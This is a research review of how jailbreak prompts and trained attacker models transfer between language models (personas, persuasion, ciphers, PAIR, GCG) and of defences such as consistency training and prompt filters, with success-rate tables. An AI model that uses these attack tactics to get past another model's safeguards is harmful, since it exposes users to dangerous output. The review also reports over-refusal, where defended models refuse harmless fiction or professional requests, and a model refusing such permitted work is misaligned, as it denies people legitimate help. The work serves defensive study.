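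This is one jailbreak, though, and the researchers had reason to expect that it would work. It doesn't tell us what share of V3.2's jailbreaks survive in V4-Pro. A test by the cloud company Ubicloud suggests that many older prompts fail. It used stored prompts from PAIR and from GCG, a white-box method that adds near-gibberish to a request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 out of 100 for resisting them, against 99.5 to 100 for three other current models, including Claude Opus 4.8. (This is a vendor's own benchmark, so it deserves less weight than FAR.AI's result.)

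If both results are right, V4-Pro resists most prompts from the archive but fails every time against one prompt that anyone could find online. The risk can therefore be high even when the average transfer rate is low, because an attacker can pick the one prompt that works.

### Do similar models share weaknesses?

Angell and colleagues studied what predicts whether a jailbreak prompt that works on one model will work on another. They applied 33 published jailbreak methods to each of 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A judge scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and useful). They measured a prompt's strength on a model by its average score over ten replies. They counted a prompt as successful on a new model if at least one of that model's ten replies scored 0.5 or higher.

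They also needed a measure of how alike two models are. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal numbers at the end of each one, about four-fifths of the way through the network. For every instruction, they then found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. One model might place a question about leek soup near questions about stock and slow cooking. If a second model groups the same questions together, the two are alike in that respect. Treating each such neighbour as a link, the measure is:

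Similarity = links that both models have ÷ links that at least one of them has

A value of 1 would mean that the models group every instruction identically. Few pairs scored above 0.5.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed good transfer. In a seminar on the work, Angell (2026) said similarity and transfer correlate only loosely. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama.

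The prediction score improves on the percentages from PAIR and TAP because a target that any prompt can break doesn't raise it. It measures whether the prompts that did best on the first model are the ones that broke the second. But some jailbreak methods work on almost every model and others on almost none, which alone would produce a fairly good prediction for any two models. This may explain why some dissimilar pairs scored well.

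To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more alike. In three pairs from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to harmless instructions and on its own refusals of harmful ones. In the largest pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained model then worked more often on the model it had imitated, though the gain was small for the smaller models. The paper's later version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, concludes that transfer comes from the way models represent text rather than from incidental flaws.

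The retraining also made one model safer, which suggests another possible reading. Qwen 2.5 7B had been very weak against a well-known template that casts the model as an amoral character. It became much more resistant after learning from Llama 3.1 8B, which resists that template, even though the retraining included no jailbreaks. This fits the idea that when a model takes on another's representations, it also takes on its weaknesses and strengths. But retraining may instead mostly remove jailbreaks that work on only a few models. Measured transfer would then rise because the remaining jailbreaks work well across models. Retraining a model on its own harmless answers, with the same refusals, would help distinguish these explanations.

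Someone at the seminar also objected that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after its refusal training, yet respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist, but argued that they make a correlation found with harmless prompts alone more impressive. Both points seem right. Similarity on harmless text gives some indication of which prompts will carry over, but not of how strongly the new model will resist them.

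### Personas that move between models

*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persona prompts developed on one model work on others. The researchers started with 35 descriptions of characters from novels and films. Software then combined and reworded these over 40 rounds, keeping the versions that drew the fewest refusals from GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The personas don't mention a particular request, so the researchers could put the same one before any question to any model.

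They moved the best persona for each of these two models, unchanged, to other models. The last column adds persuasive rewrites of the requests, made with Zeng and colleagues' method. All the figures are for AdvBench, and the arrows show the effect of adding the persona:

| Persona from → new target | Refusals | Harmful replies | Harmful replies with persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 99.2% → 1.5% | 3.7% → 4.8% | 54.6% → 71.0% |
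| GPT-4o mini → Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.6% → 24.6% | 0.2% → 9.6% | 59.8% → 80.4% |
| GPT-4o mini → Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% → 87.5% | 4.6% → 5.6% | 49.3% → 80.5% |
| GPT-4o → DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7% → 62.7% | 1.9% → 3.3% | 48.9% → 63.6% |

The persona nearly eliminated refusals on GPT-4o but produced hardly any harmful answers, because the model gave evasive answers instead of refusing. The same thing happened on the models where the personas had evolved, so the lack of harmful answers wasn't a failure of transfer. The software had selected personas for reducing refusals, and that effect carried over to GPT-4o. Counting only refusal phrases would have made this look like a nearly perfect transferable jailbreak.

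When combined with persuasion, the persona raised the share of harmful replies on every new model, by 15 to 31 percentage points. The gain was largest on Llama, where the persona alone had barely reduced refusals, so a persona's effect by itself is a poor predictor of how much it adds to persuasion. On GPT-4o, the persona, which had evolved on another model, did about as well as the one evolved on GPT-4o itself (71.0% and 71.2%).

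The results were less consistent on a second set of 1,200 requests that were already written as jailbreaks. The persona alone raised the rate of harmful replies by 0.2 to 17 percentage points. The scoring on this set is also harder to trust. For the original prompts on Llama, the researchers report 93.4% refusals and 24.0% harmful replies, so at least 17% of the replies counted as both. An overlap that large suggests that one of the two judges was often wrong, although some models do refuse and then help anyway.

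### An attacker trained on someone else

Testing whether an attacker that works on one model also works on another requires a different experiment. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to persuade a target over up to five messages. The attacker's system prompt lists all 40 of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques, with definitions and examples. Before each message, the attacker writes a short analysis of the target's last reply and names the technique it will use next.

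The researchers trained four versions, each against a different target, and tried every version on all four. These are the average success rates over three sets of harmful requests, with each attacker's own training target in bold:

| Attacker trained on | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | **81.0%** | 89.0% | 74.1% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3% | **93.0%** | 69.6% | 88.4% |
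| Gemma 2 9B | 68.6% | 91.7% | **80.5%** | 93.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.4% | 84.9% | 42.3% | **94.6%** |

Every attacker succeeded at least 84% of the time against Qwen and Mistral, regardless of which model it had trained against. Training made much more difference against Llama and Gemma, where attackers that had trained against a different model succeeded 42% to 74% of the time.

Feng and colleagues conclude that harder training targets produce attackers that transfer better. Averaged over the three models each attacker was not trained on, the scores are 84.6% for the attacker trained on Gemma and 57.2% for the one trained on Mistral. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Mistral attacker was tested on both hard targets and the Gemma attacker on only one. Comparing attackers on the same target still supports the conclusion, and the Mistral attacker remains far behind, but some of the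 gaps shrink. On Llama, for instance, the Gemma attacker beats the Qwen attacker by 7 points, while their averages differ by 11.5.

Before the main training, each attacker learned the format from 5,686 example conversations spread evenly over all four targets, so no target was wholly new to it. The examples weren't selected for success, which limits the problem, but an attacker trained on no conversations with a target might do worse against it.

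The same experiment also measured prompt transfer. The researchers took the conversations that had succeeded on one model and replayed them word for word on the other three:

| Original target | Same attacker, new messages | Old conversations replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.6% | 66.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.2% | 41.0% |

The attackers did 16 to 23 points better when they could write new messages than the replays did, even though the replays included only conversations that had already worked. This is good evidence that a trained attacker learns something more general than a set of successful sentences. Most successes came with the first message, so reacting to replies can't explain the whole difference. New wording for the request and more chances to try probably explain some of it.

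The Mistral attacker may transfer poorly because Mistral is so easy to jailbreak that an attacker earns its reward without learning to overcome resistance. Feng and colleagues suggest instead that the attacker learns techniques that fail on other models. Techniques based on commitment and relationships, such as asking for a small favour first, made up 7.8% of successes on Mistral and at most 2.5% on any other model. But 7.8% is too small a share to explain a shortfall of 20 or 30 points.

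### Relatives, shared representations or weak targets?

Shared training is the most obvious explanation for transfer between related models, such as two DeepSeek models or GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied models made by further training Llama 2 7B. A classifier that used the original model's internal numbers could predict, with around 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak would also work on a derivative the classifier had never seen. The derivatives had evidently kept some of the original's weaknesses.

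Jailbreak prompts don't always transfer, even between closely related models. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) reports tests of AutoDAN's prompts for Llama 2 7B on six other models. The success figure was 35 for Vicuna 7B, 7 for GPT-3.5, and 0 or 1 for Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and GPT-4. The prompts almost never worked on Llama 2 13B, even though it is a larger version of the original target. Vicuna also descends from Llama, but its safety training is much weaker. The paper suggests that models understand harmfulness in different ways, which would limit transfer between them.

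That finding and the one from Angell and colleagues could both be true, because similarity is a matter of degree and no pair of models in their study was close to identical. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) helps explain why. It distinguishes attacks on the input from attacks that directly alter a model's internal activity. The internal attacks jailbroke the language models they were designed for but failed on others, because each model represents information differently. Attacks on the input, which include role-play, persuasion and euphemism, can transfer because every model receives the same text.

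Whether a given model will fall to an attack seems to depend most on how weak the model is. This explains why every attacker in Feng and colleagues' table broke Qwen and Mistral. It also fits FAR.AI's July 2026 test of 500 expert-chosen attacks. The totals for each model imply that at least 116 of the attacks were universal jailbreaks for both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while none was for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Weakness is enough to explain why two weak models fail in the same places, without a theory of shared representations.

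Similarity between two models helps predict which prompts will carry over, but the weakness of the target model does not. Models probably become similar partly because they share training data, so similarity and shared data are hard to treat as competing explanations. Testing the role of the data would require training several models from scratch on different text with the same safety training, which is expensive.

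### How each tactic travels

Fictional framing works on several models, but at very different rates. In the PsychJail conversations, messages labelled as storytelling broke Qwen 63% of the time, Gemma 47% and Llama 38%. Zeng and colleagues list storytelling as a persuasion technique, so the label may cover moving anecdotes as well as requests set inside a novel. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), which studies narrative framing, reports success on 100% of misinformation requests with GPT-4 and 33.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

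Persuasion transfers between models about as well, at least when it relies on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' persuasive rewrites, which used no persona, got four models from four developers to give harmful replies to 49% to 60% of the AdvBench requests. Results for individual techniques vary more from model to model. In the PsychJail conversations, a logical argument worked 53% of the time on Llama and 47% on Qwen, while citing evidence worked 10% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. Appeals to shared values almost never worked on Llama.

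The attackers chose which techniques to use, so these rates aren't a fair test of each one. Later messages dealt only with requests on which earlier messages had failed, and the attackers never used 13 of the 40 techniques, including reciprocity. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would assign techniques at random.

Whether role-play transfers between models depends on whether the text is fixed. The amoral-character template that worked so well on Qwen was very strong on only three to six of the 20 models Angell and colleagues tested. Everyday roles are also unpredictable. In Park and colleagues' tests, the same personality could help an attack on one model and hinder it on another. Zhang and colleagues' personas did much better, but only after a search had selected them for reducing refusals. Maple and colleagues report a high average for role-play, but they haven't published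 results for each model, so the average doesn't show how widely it transfers.

Even successive models from one developer can be vulnerable on different subjects, as Franco's tests of three Anthropic models showed. A cover story may therefore carry over between models for one kind of request but not for another.

Ciphers seem to transfer least well between models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports, based on a qualitative analysis, that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers. The paper attributes this to ordinary language exploiting what models have in common, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. "Persona-style" is broader than role-play here. Angell used the term in the seminar for rewrites that appeal to authority or claim an educational purpose, so the comparison is closer to one between natural language and codes.

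The gap may also exist because many of the 20 models were small, and a small model may fail to decode the request. Angell gave an example in which a model misunderstood a request with its vowels removed and returned harmless advice. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less ability under ciphers, so a cipher that gets past one frontier model's safeguards might be more likely to work on another than these results suggest.

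None of these studies tests euphemism alone. Golchin and Wetter come closest to measuring whether it transfers, because they sent the same rewrites to ten models without first selecting the rewrites that worked. But those rewrites also used invented settings. Huang and colleagues' tactful rewording added no story and worked on more than one older model, though some of it also made the question milder. A clean test would soften only the vocabulary, send the same prompts to several current models, and count every prompt, including those that failed on the first model.

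## Do defences built on known tactics hold against others?

Defences built on known tactics often stop new wordings and even some new tactics. But some do so partly by refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Developers therefore need to know whether a defence responds to a request's harmful goal or to its resemblance to a known tactic.

### Three uses for a successful attack

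Suppose a tester gets the soup recipe by asking the restaurant's chatbot to speak as the grandmother who invented it. The developer could pair that prompt with a polite refusal and train the chatbot on the pair. The developer could also use the prompt to train a classifier that screens messages before the chatbot reads them, or replies before the visitor sees them. Or the developer could save it as a regression test, sending it to every new version to check that the old weakness hasn't returned.

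Passing a regression test shows only that one prompt no longer works, but the test is still worth running. If DeepSeek had saved the fake test-mode prompt used on DeepSeek-V3.2 and run it on V4-Pro, it would have found the same weakness.

Training and classifiers are supposed to block more than the saved prompt, but it's easy to misjudge what they have learned. A chatbot that now refuses the grandmother prompt may have learned to withhold the recipe, or just to refuse to play a grandmother. To find out, the developer could request the recipe in a new disguise, then ask the chatbot to play a grandmother talking about her garden. Many studies run only the first of these tests.

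### Training on jailbreak prompts

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained models to answer as if the disguise weren't there. They paired 100 harmful requests from HarmBench with jailbreak versions from PAIR. The model in training receives the jailbreak and writes a reply. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain request, which it normally refuses, and calculates how likely it would have been to write the same reply. Each word then gets a penalty:

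penalty = log *p*(word | jailbreak) − log *p*₀(word | plain request)

Here *p* is the probability from the model in training and *p*₀ is the probability from the frozen copy, both given the earlier words of the reply. The penalty is large when the model writes something the frozen copy would not have, so training pushes the model towards its answer to the plain request.

On 100 other requests with similar jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 32–38% to 0–1% across three small open models. New attackers trained against each model succeeded on 97% of requests against the undefended models and on almost none against the defended ones. An older method, which trains on refusals written in advance, let through about 5% on average (the paper's abstract implies 13%).

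This is good evidence that the defence doesn't depend on the exact wording of the training prompts. The evidence about new tactics is weaker, because the new attacker could have settled on tactics much like PAIR's. In addition, all the training requests were harmful, so a model that had learned to refuse stories would have done just as well on these tests. In one of the paper's examples of success, the trained model refuses a user's request for a film scene in which a scammer contacts a victim, although a real screenwriter could have sent the same message.

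Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested for this problem directly. They trained two small Llama 3 models on jailbreaks that had sometimes worked on them. They then measured how often the models refused harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak, with the same role-play and hypothetical set-ups. These are the results for the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters:

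| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Ordinary harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone made the model refuse more than 80% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised the refusal rate by only 10 percentage points, so the jailbreaks caused most of the increase. The smaller model did worse, with its refusal rate rising from 14.3% to 90.0%.

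Adding one harmless look-alike to the training data for every jailbreak undid part of the damage but let some attacks succeed again. No version of the training was best on both measures. A commercial developer would mix in far more varied data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large model. The experiment does show that the attack success rate can fall because a model has mostly learned to refuse a style.

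### Separating the goal from the framing

A defence could try to detect a prompt's goal and its disguise separately. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues tried this in *Hiding in Plain Text* (February 2026), using the internal activity of eight open models. They needed some prompts with the same goal but different framings, and others with the same framing but different goals. Starting with PAIR's jailbreaks and a public set of harmless requests, they had GPT-4.1 write up to ten variations of each kind for every prompt. The dataset has 6,269 prompts, including the plain requests.

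They then trained a small network to convert a model's activity into two sets of numbers, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training minimised this sum, in simplified form:

loss = contrast + λ₁ × overlap + λ₂ × reconstruction error

The contrast term falls when prompts with the same goal get similar goal numbers and prompts with the same framing get similar framing numbers. The overlap term penalises information shared between the goal numbers and the framing numbers. The last term penalises the loss of information from the original activity, and the λs set the weight of each term.

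Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing numbers. It measures how far a prompt's framing is from the usual pattern in about 1,200 harmless prompts, and flags the prompt if the distance passes a threshold. In theory that threshold should flag about 5% of similar harmless prompts. The table compares FrameShield with JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads internal activity. For the last column, the researchers left whole categories of goal, such as fraud, out of the harmless reference prompts and tested on those categories:

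| Model | JBShield accuracy | FrameShield accuracy | FrameShield, new kinds of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 94% | 65% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 81% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 76% | 83% |
| Average of all eight models | 67% | 81% | 74% |

FrameShield beat JBShield on every model, though this version used 250 labelled prompts to choose which layer of the model to read. A simpler version that always reads the last layer averaged 73%.

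FrameShield's accuracy fell on five of the eight models when the goals were unfamiliar, although Farzam and colleagues argue that it should work on such goals because it uses only framing. Accuracy probably fell because the method does not fully separate framing from the goal. In Llama 3 8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the numbers meant to capture framing, and the goal explained 18%.

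Farzam and colleagues deliberately allowed some overlap, which may help. Their harmless prompts include one from a novelist who wants a scene about getting home safely after drinking. A detector that relied only on the framing could hardly distinguish this prompt from one in which a novelist wants a scene that requires instructions for a crime.

The test left out only kinds of goal, not kinds of framing, so it doesn't show whether FrameShield would catch a new tactic. The accuracy figures also combine missed attacks with false alarms, so they don't show how many harmless stories the detector would block. Using FrameShield also requires access to a model's internal activity.

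### Screening prompts with small models

Another approach is to test each prompt on a small model before the large one receives it. Since jailbreaks often transfer between models, a prompt that works on a large model may also draw a harmful reply from a tiny one. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, May 2026) builds a filter on this idea. A draft model with about 125 million parameters writes 20 replies to each incoming prompt. LlamaGuard 2, a safety classifier, reads the prompt with each reply. If it marks more than 15% of the replies as unsafe, the large model never receives the prompt.

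The filter doesn't need to recognise a tactic, because it judges the replies as well as the prompt. Compared with using LlamaGuard 2 on the prompt alone, it reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4%. That average combines two very different results:

- For GCG's near-gibberish prompts, misses fell by 57%.
- For AutoDAN's variations on human-written jailbreaks, they fell by 7.74%.

AutoDAN's prompts also transferred less well to the small models, which probably explains the difference. On its own, LlamaGuard 2 caught 71.6% of AutoDAN's prompts for Llama 3 70B. If the 7.74% is a relative reduction and applies to these prompts, the share that gets through would fall only from about 28% to 26%.

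The average leaves out PAIR, even though the researchers also used it to generate prompts. PAIR's role-play and persuasion are closest to what an attacker with ordinary access would write, so the average is little evidence of how well the defence handles those tactics. Ciphers may be especially hard for the defence, because a tiny model that can't decode a request will write something harmless. The model could also miss the meaning of a euphemism, with a similar result.

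Cai and colleagues also argue that attackers would find it difficult to design prompts that fool the large model but not the small one, because the models split text into different units. That is a reasonable point about attacks like GCG, which search over those units, but an attacker writing ordinary sentences could keep trying prompts until one got through. The paper doesn't test either kind of attacker.

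The filter passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as LlamaGuard 2 alone. Those prompts were everyday writing, reasoning and general-knowledge questions, which look nothing like jailbreaks. False alarms can be more common on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two other defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and coding questions, but they raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

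### Leaving a tactic out of training

The most direct way to test a defence against unknown tactics is to hide one from it. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a small classifier on every type of jailbreak except one, then tested it on the missing type. They repeated this for five types:

| Type left out of training | Share caught |
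|---|---|
| Character role-play | 96% |
| Claiming to be a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming special access | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

For comparison, the classifier caught 98.3% of jailbreaks when it was trained on every type. Leaving a tactic out of training therefore lowered the detection rate very little, at least on this data.

The five types have a lot in common, though. Three belong to the same family, so when one of those was left out, two similar types remained in the training data. The prompts came mainly from the collection that Shen and colleagues gathered in 2023, and their most common keywords include "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "DAN". A classifier could score well by recognising how people wrote shared jailbreaks that year. The classifier did worst on ethical appeals, which Hawkins and colleagues consider the most distinct type.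 None of the five types was euphemism.

Some examples of the hidden type may also have stayed in the training data, because the researchers used other classifiers to label most of the jailbreaks by type. They report only that those labels were more than 80% accurate.

A stricter approach would give the detector no jailbreaks at all. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes one that starts only with harmless prompts and openly harmful requests, so it can't learn the look of a known tactic. The paper also proposes a useful measure, the chance that an attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes the detector:

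evasion success rate = attack success rate × (1 − detection rate)

If a detector catches 90% of attempts, and catches successful and failed attacks equally often, an attack that works 20% of the time will succeed undetected in 2% of attempts. The rate will be higher if successful attacks are also more likely to evade the detector.

### When a model refuses the style

Refusing prompts because of their style may also explain why three large models in the MLCommons benchmark, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative resilience gaps. A model that rejects anything resembling a jailbreak, regardless of what the prompt asks for, will look safer under attack than with plain requests. Maple and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is perfectly safe, so safety scores need to be read alongside tests of what a model can do.

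The models or the evaluator may instead have misread the altered text. The choice of requests could also have contributed, because the benchmark used only those that had already worked in plain form, and almost any rewording might have made some of them less effective. A model with a negative gap can still be vulnerable, since FAR.AI jailbroke DeepSeek-V4-Pro every time with one old prompt.

Maple and colleagues plan to test refusals of a jailbreak's style separately from refusals of its content. They expect refusing known jailbreak styles to do little harm to useful work. That is probably true for a DAN script, which few people send for an innocent reason, but much less likely to be true for stories, roles and professional explanations.

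Fable 5.1 was vulnerable to plausible professional purposes in Franco's tests. An attacker can use the same purpose or setting as a cover story that a real user gives truthfully. A developer could fix this by refusing all such requests, but that would also deny answers to a novelist who needs a convincing con artist, a history teacher who wants a propaganda speech for pupils to analyse, or a doctor who asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous.

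Gupta and colleagues' figures show that this side effect can be large, but their test prompts came from datasets, so the figures don't measure how often working writers, teachers or doctors get needless refusals. The standard tests may not measure this either. Based on thousands of prompts sent to six models, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic over-refusal tests are close to saturated, so they leave little room to tell models apart. A model could do well on those tests and still refuse a novelist whose request has a long, detailed set-up.

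Some refusals are correct, so a test can't just count them. *RefusalBench* (2026) describes a test of 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, with a separate set of 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. A similar test for fiction would pair each harmless scene with one in which the same characters ask for something dangerous.

### Should researchers publish attack prompts?

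Researchers can check a result only if they know what the testers sent, so JailbreakBench, an open benchmark, requires submitters to publish their attack prompts. Open data also lets others find problems that the original researchers missed. Because anyone can download AdvBench, Golchin and Wetter could show that it was full of trigger words and near-duplicates.

If developers train on published jailbreak prompts, their models' scores rise whether or not the models have become safer. Attackers can also reuse the prompts, especially against open-weight models that nobody can patch.

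MLCommons therefore withholds the prompts, the names of the specific attacks and the code that applies them. It publishes the taxonomy, the scoring rules and the evaluator's error rates, and lets approved auditors and researchers see the rest under controlled conditions. One member organisation has reviewed the attack code so far. Because nobody can take back a published result, Maple and colleagues judged each release by the worst realistic harm it could cause rather than the most likely harm.

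For now, they also withhold each model's results for individual subjects. Child-safety experts told them that such results would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so they expect to publish them in a later version.

The case for withholding attacks is strongest for new ones that still work, and weak for something like DAN, which attackers already have. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark behind the jailbreak tests, has a public practice set of prompts and a private official set. A jailbreak benchmark could do the same, making attacks public once they stop working on current models, though people still running older models would remain exposed.
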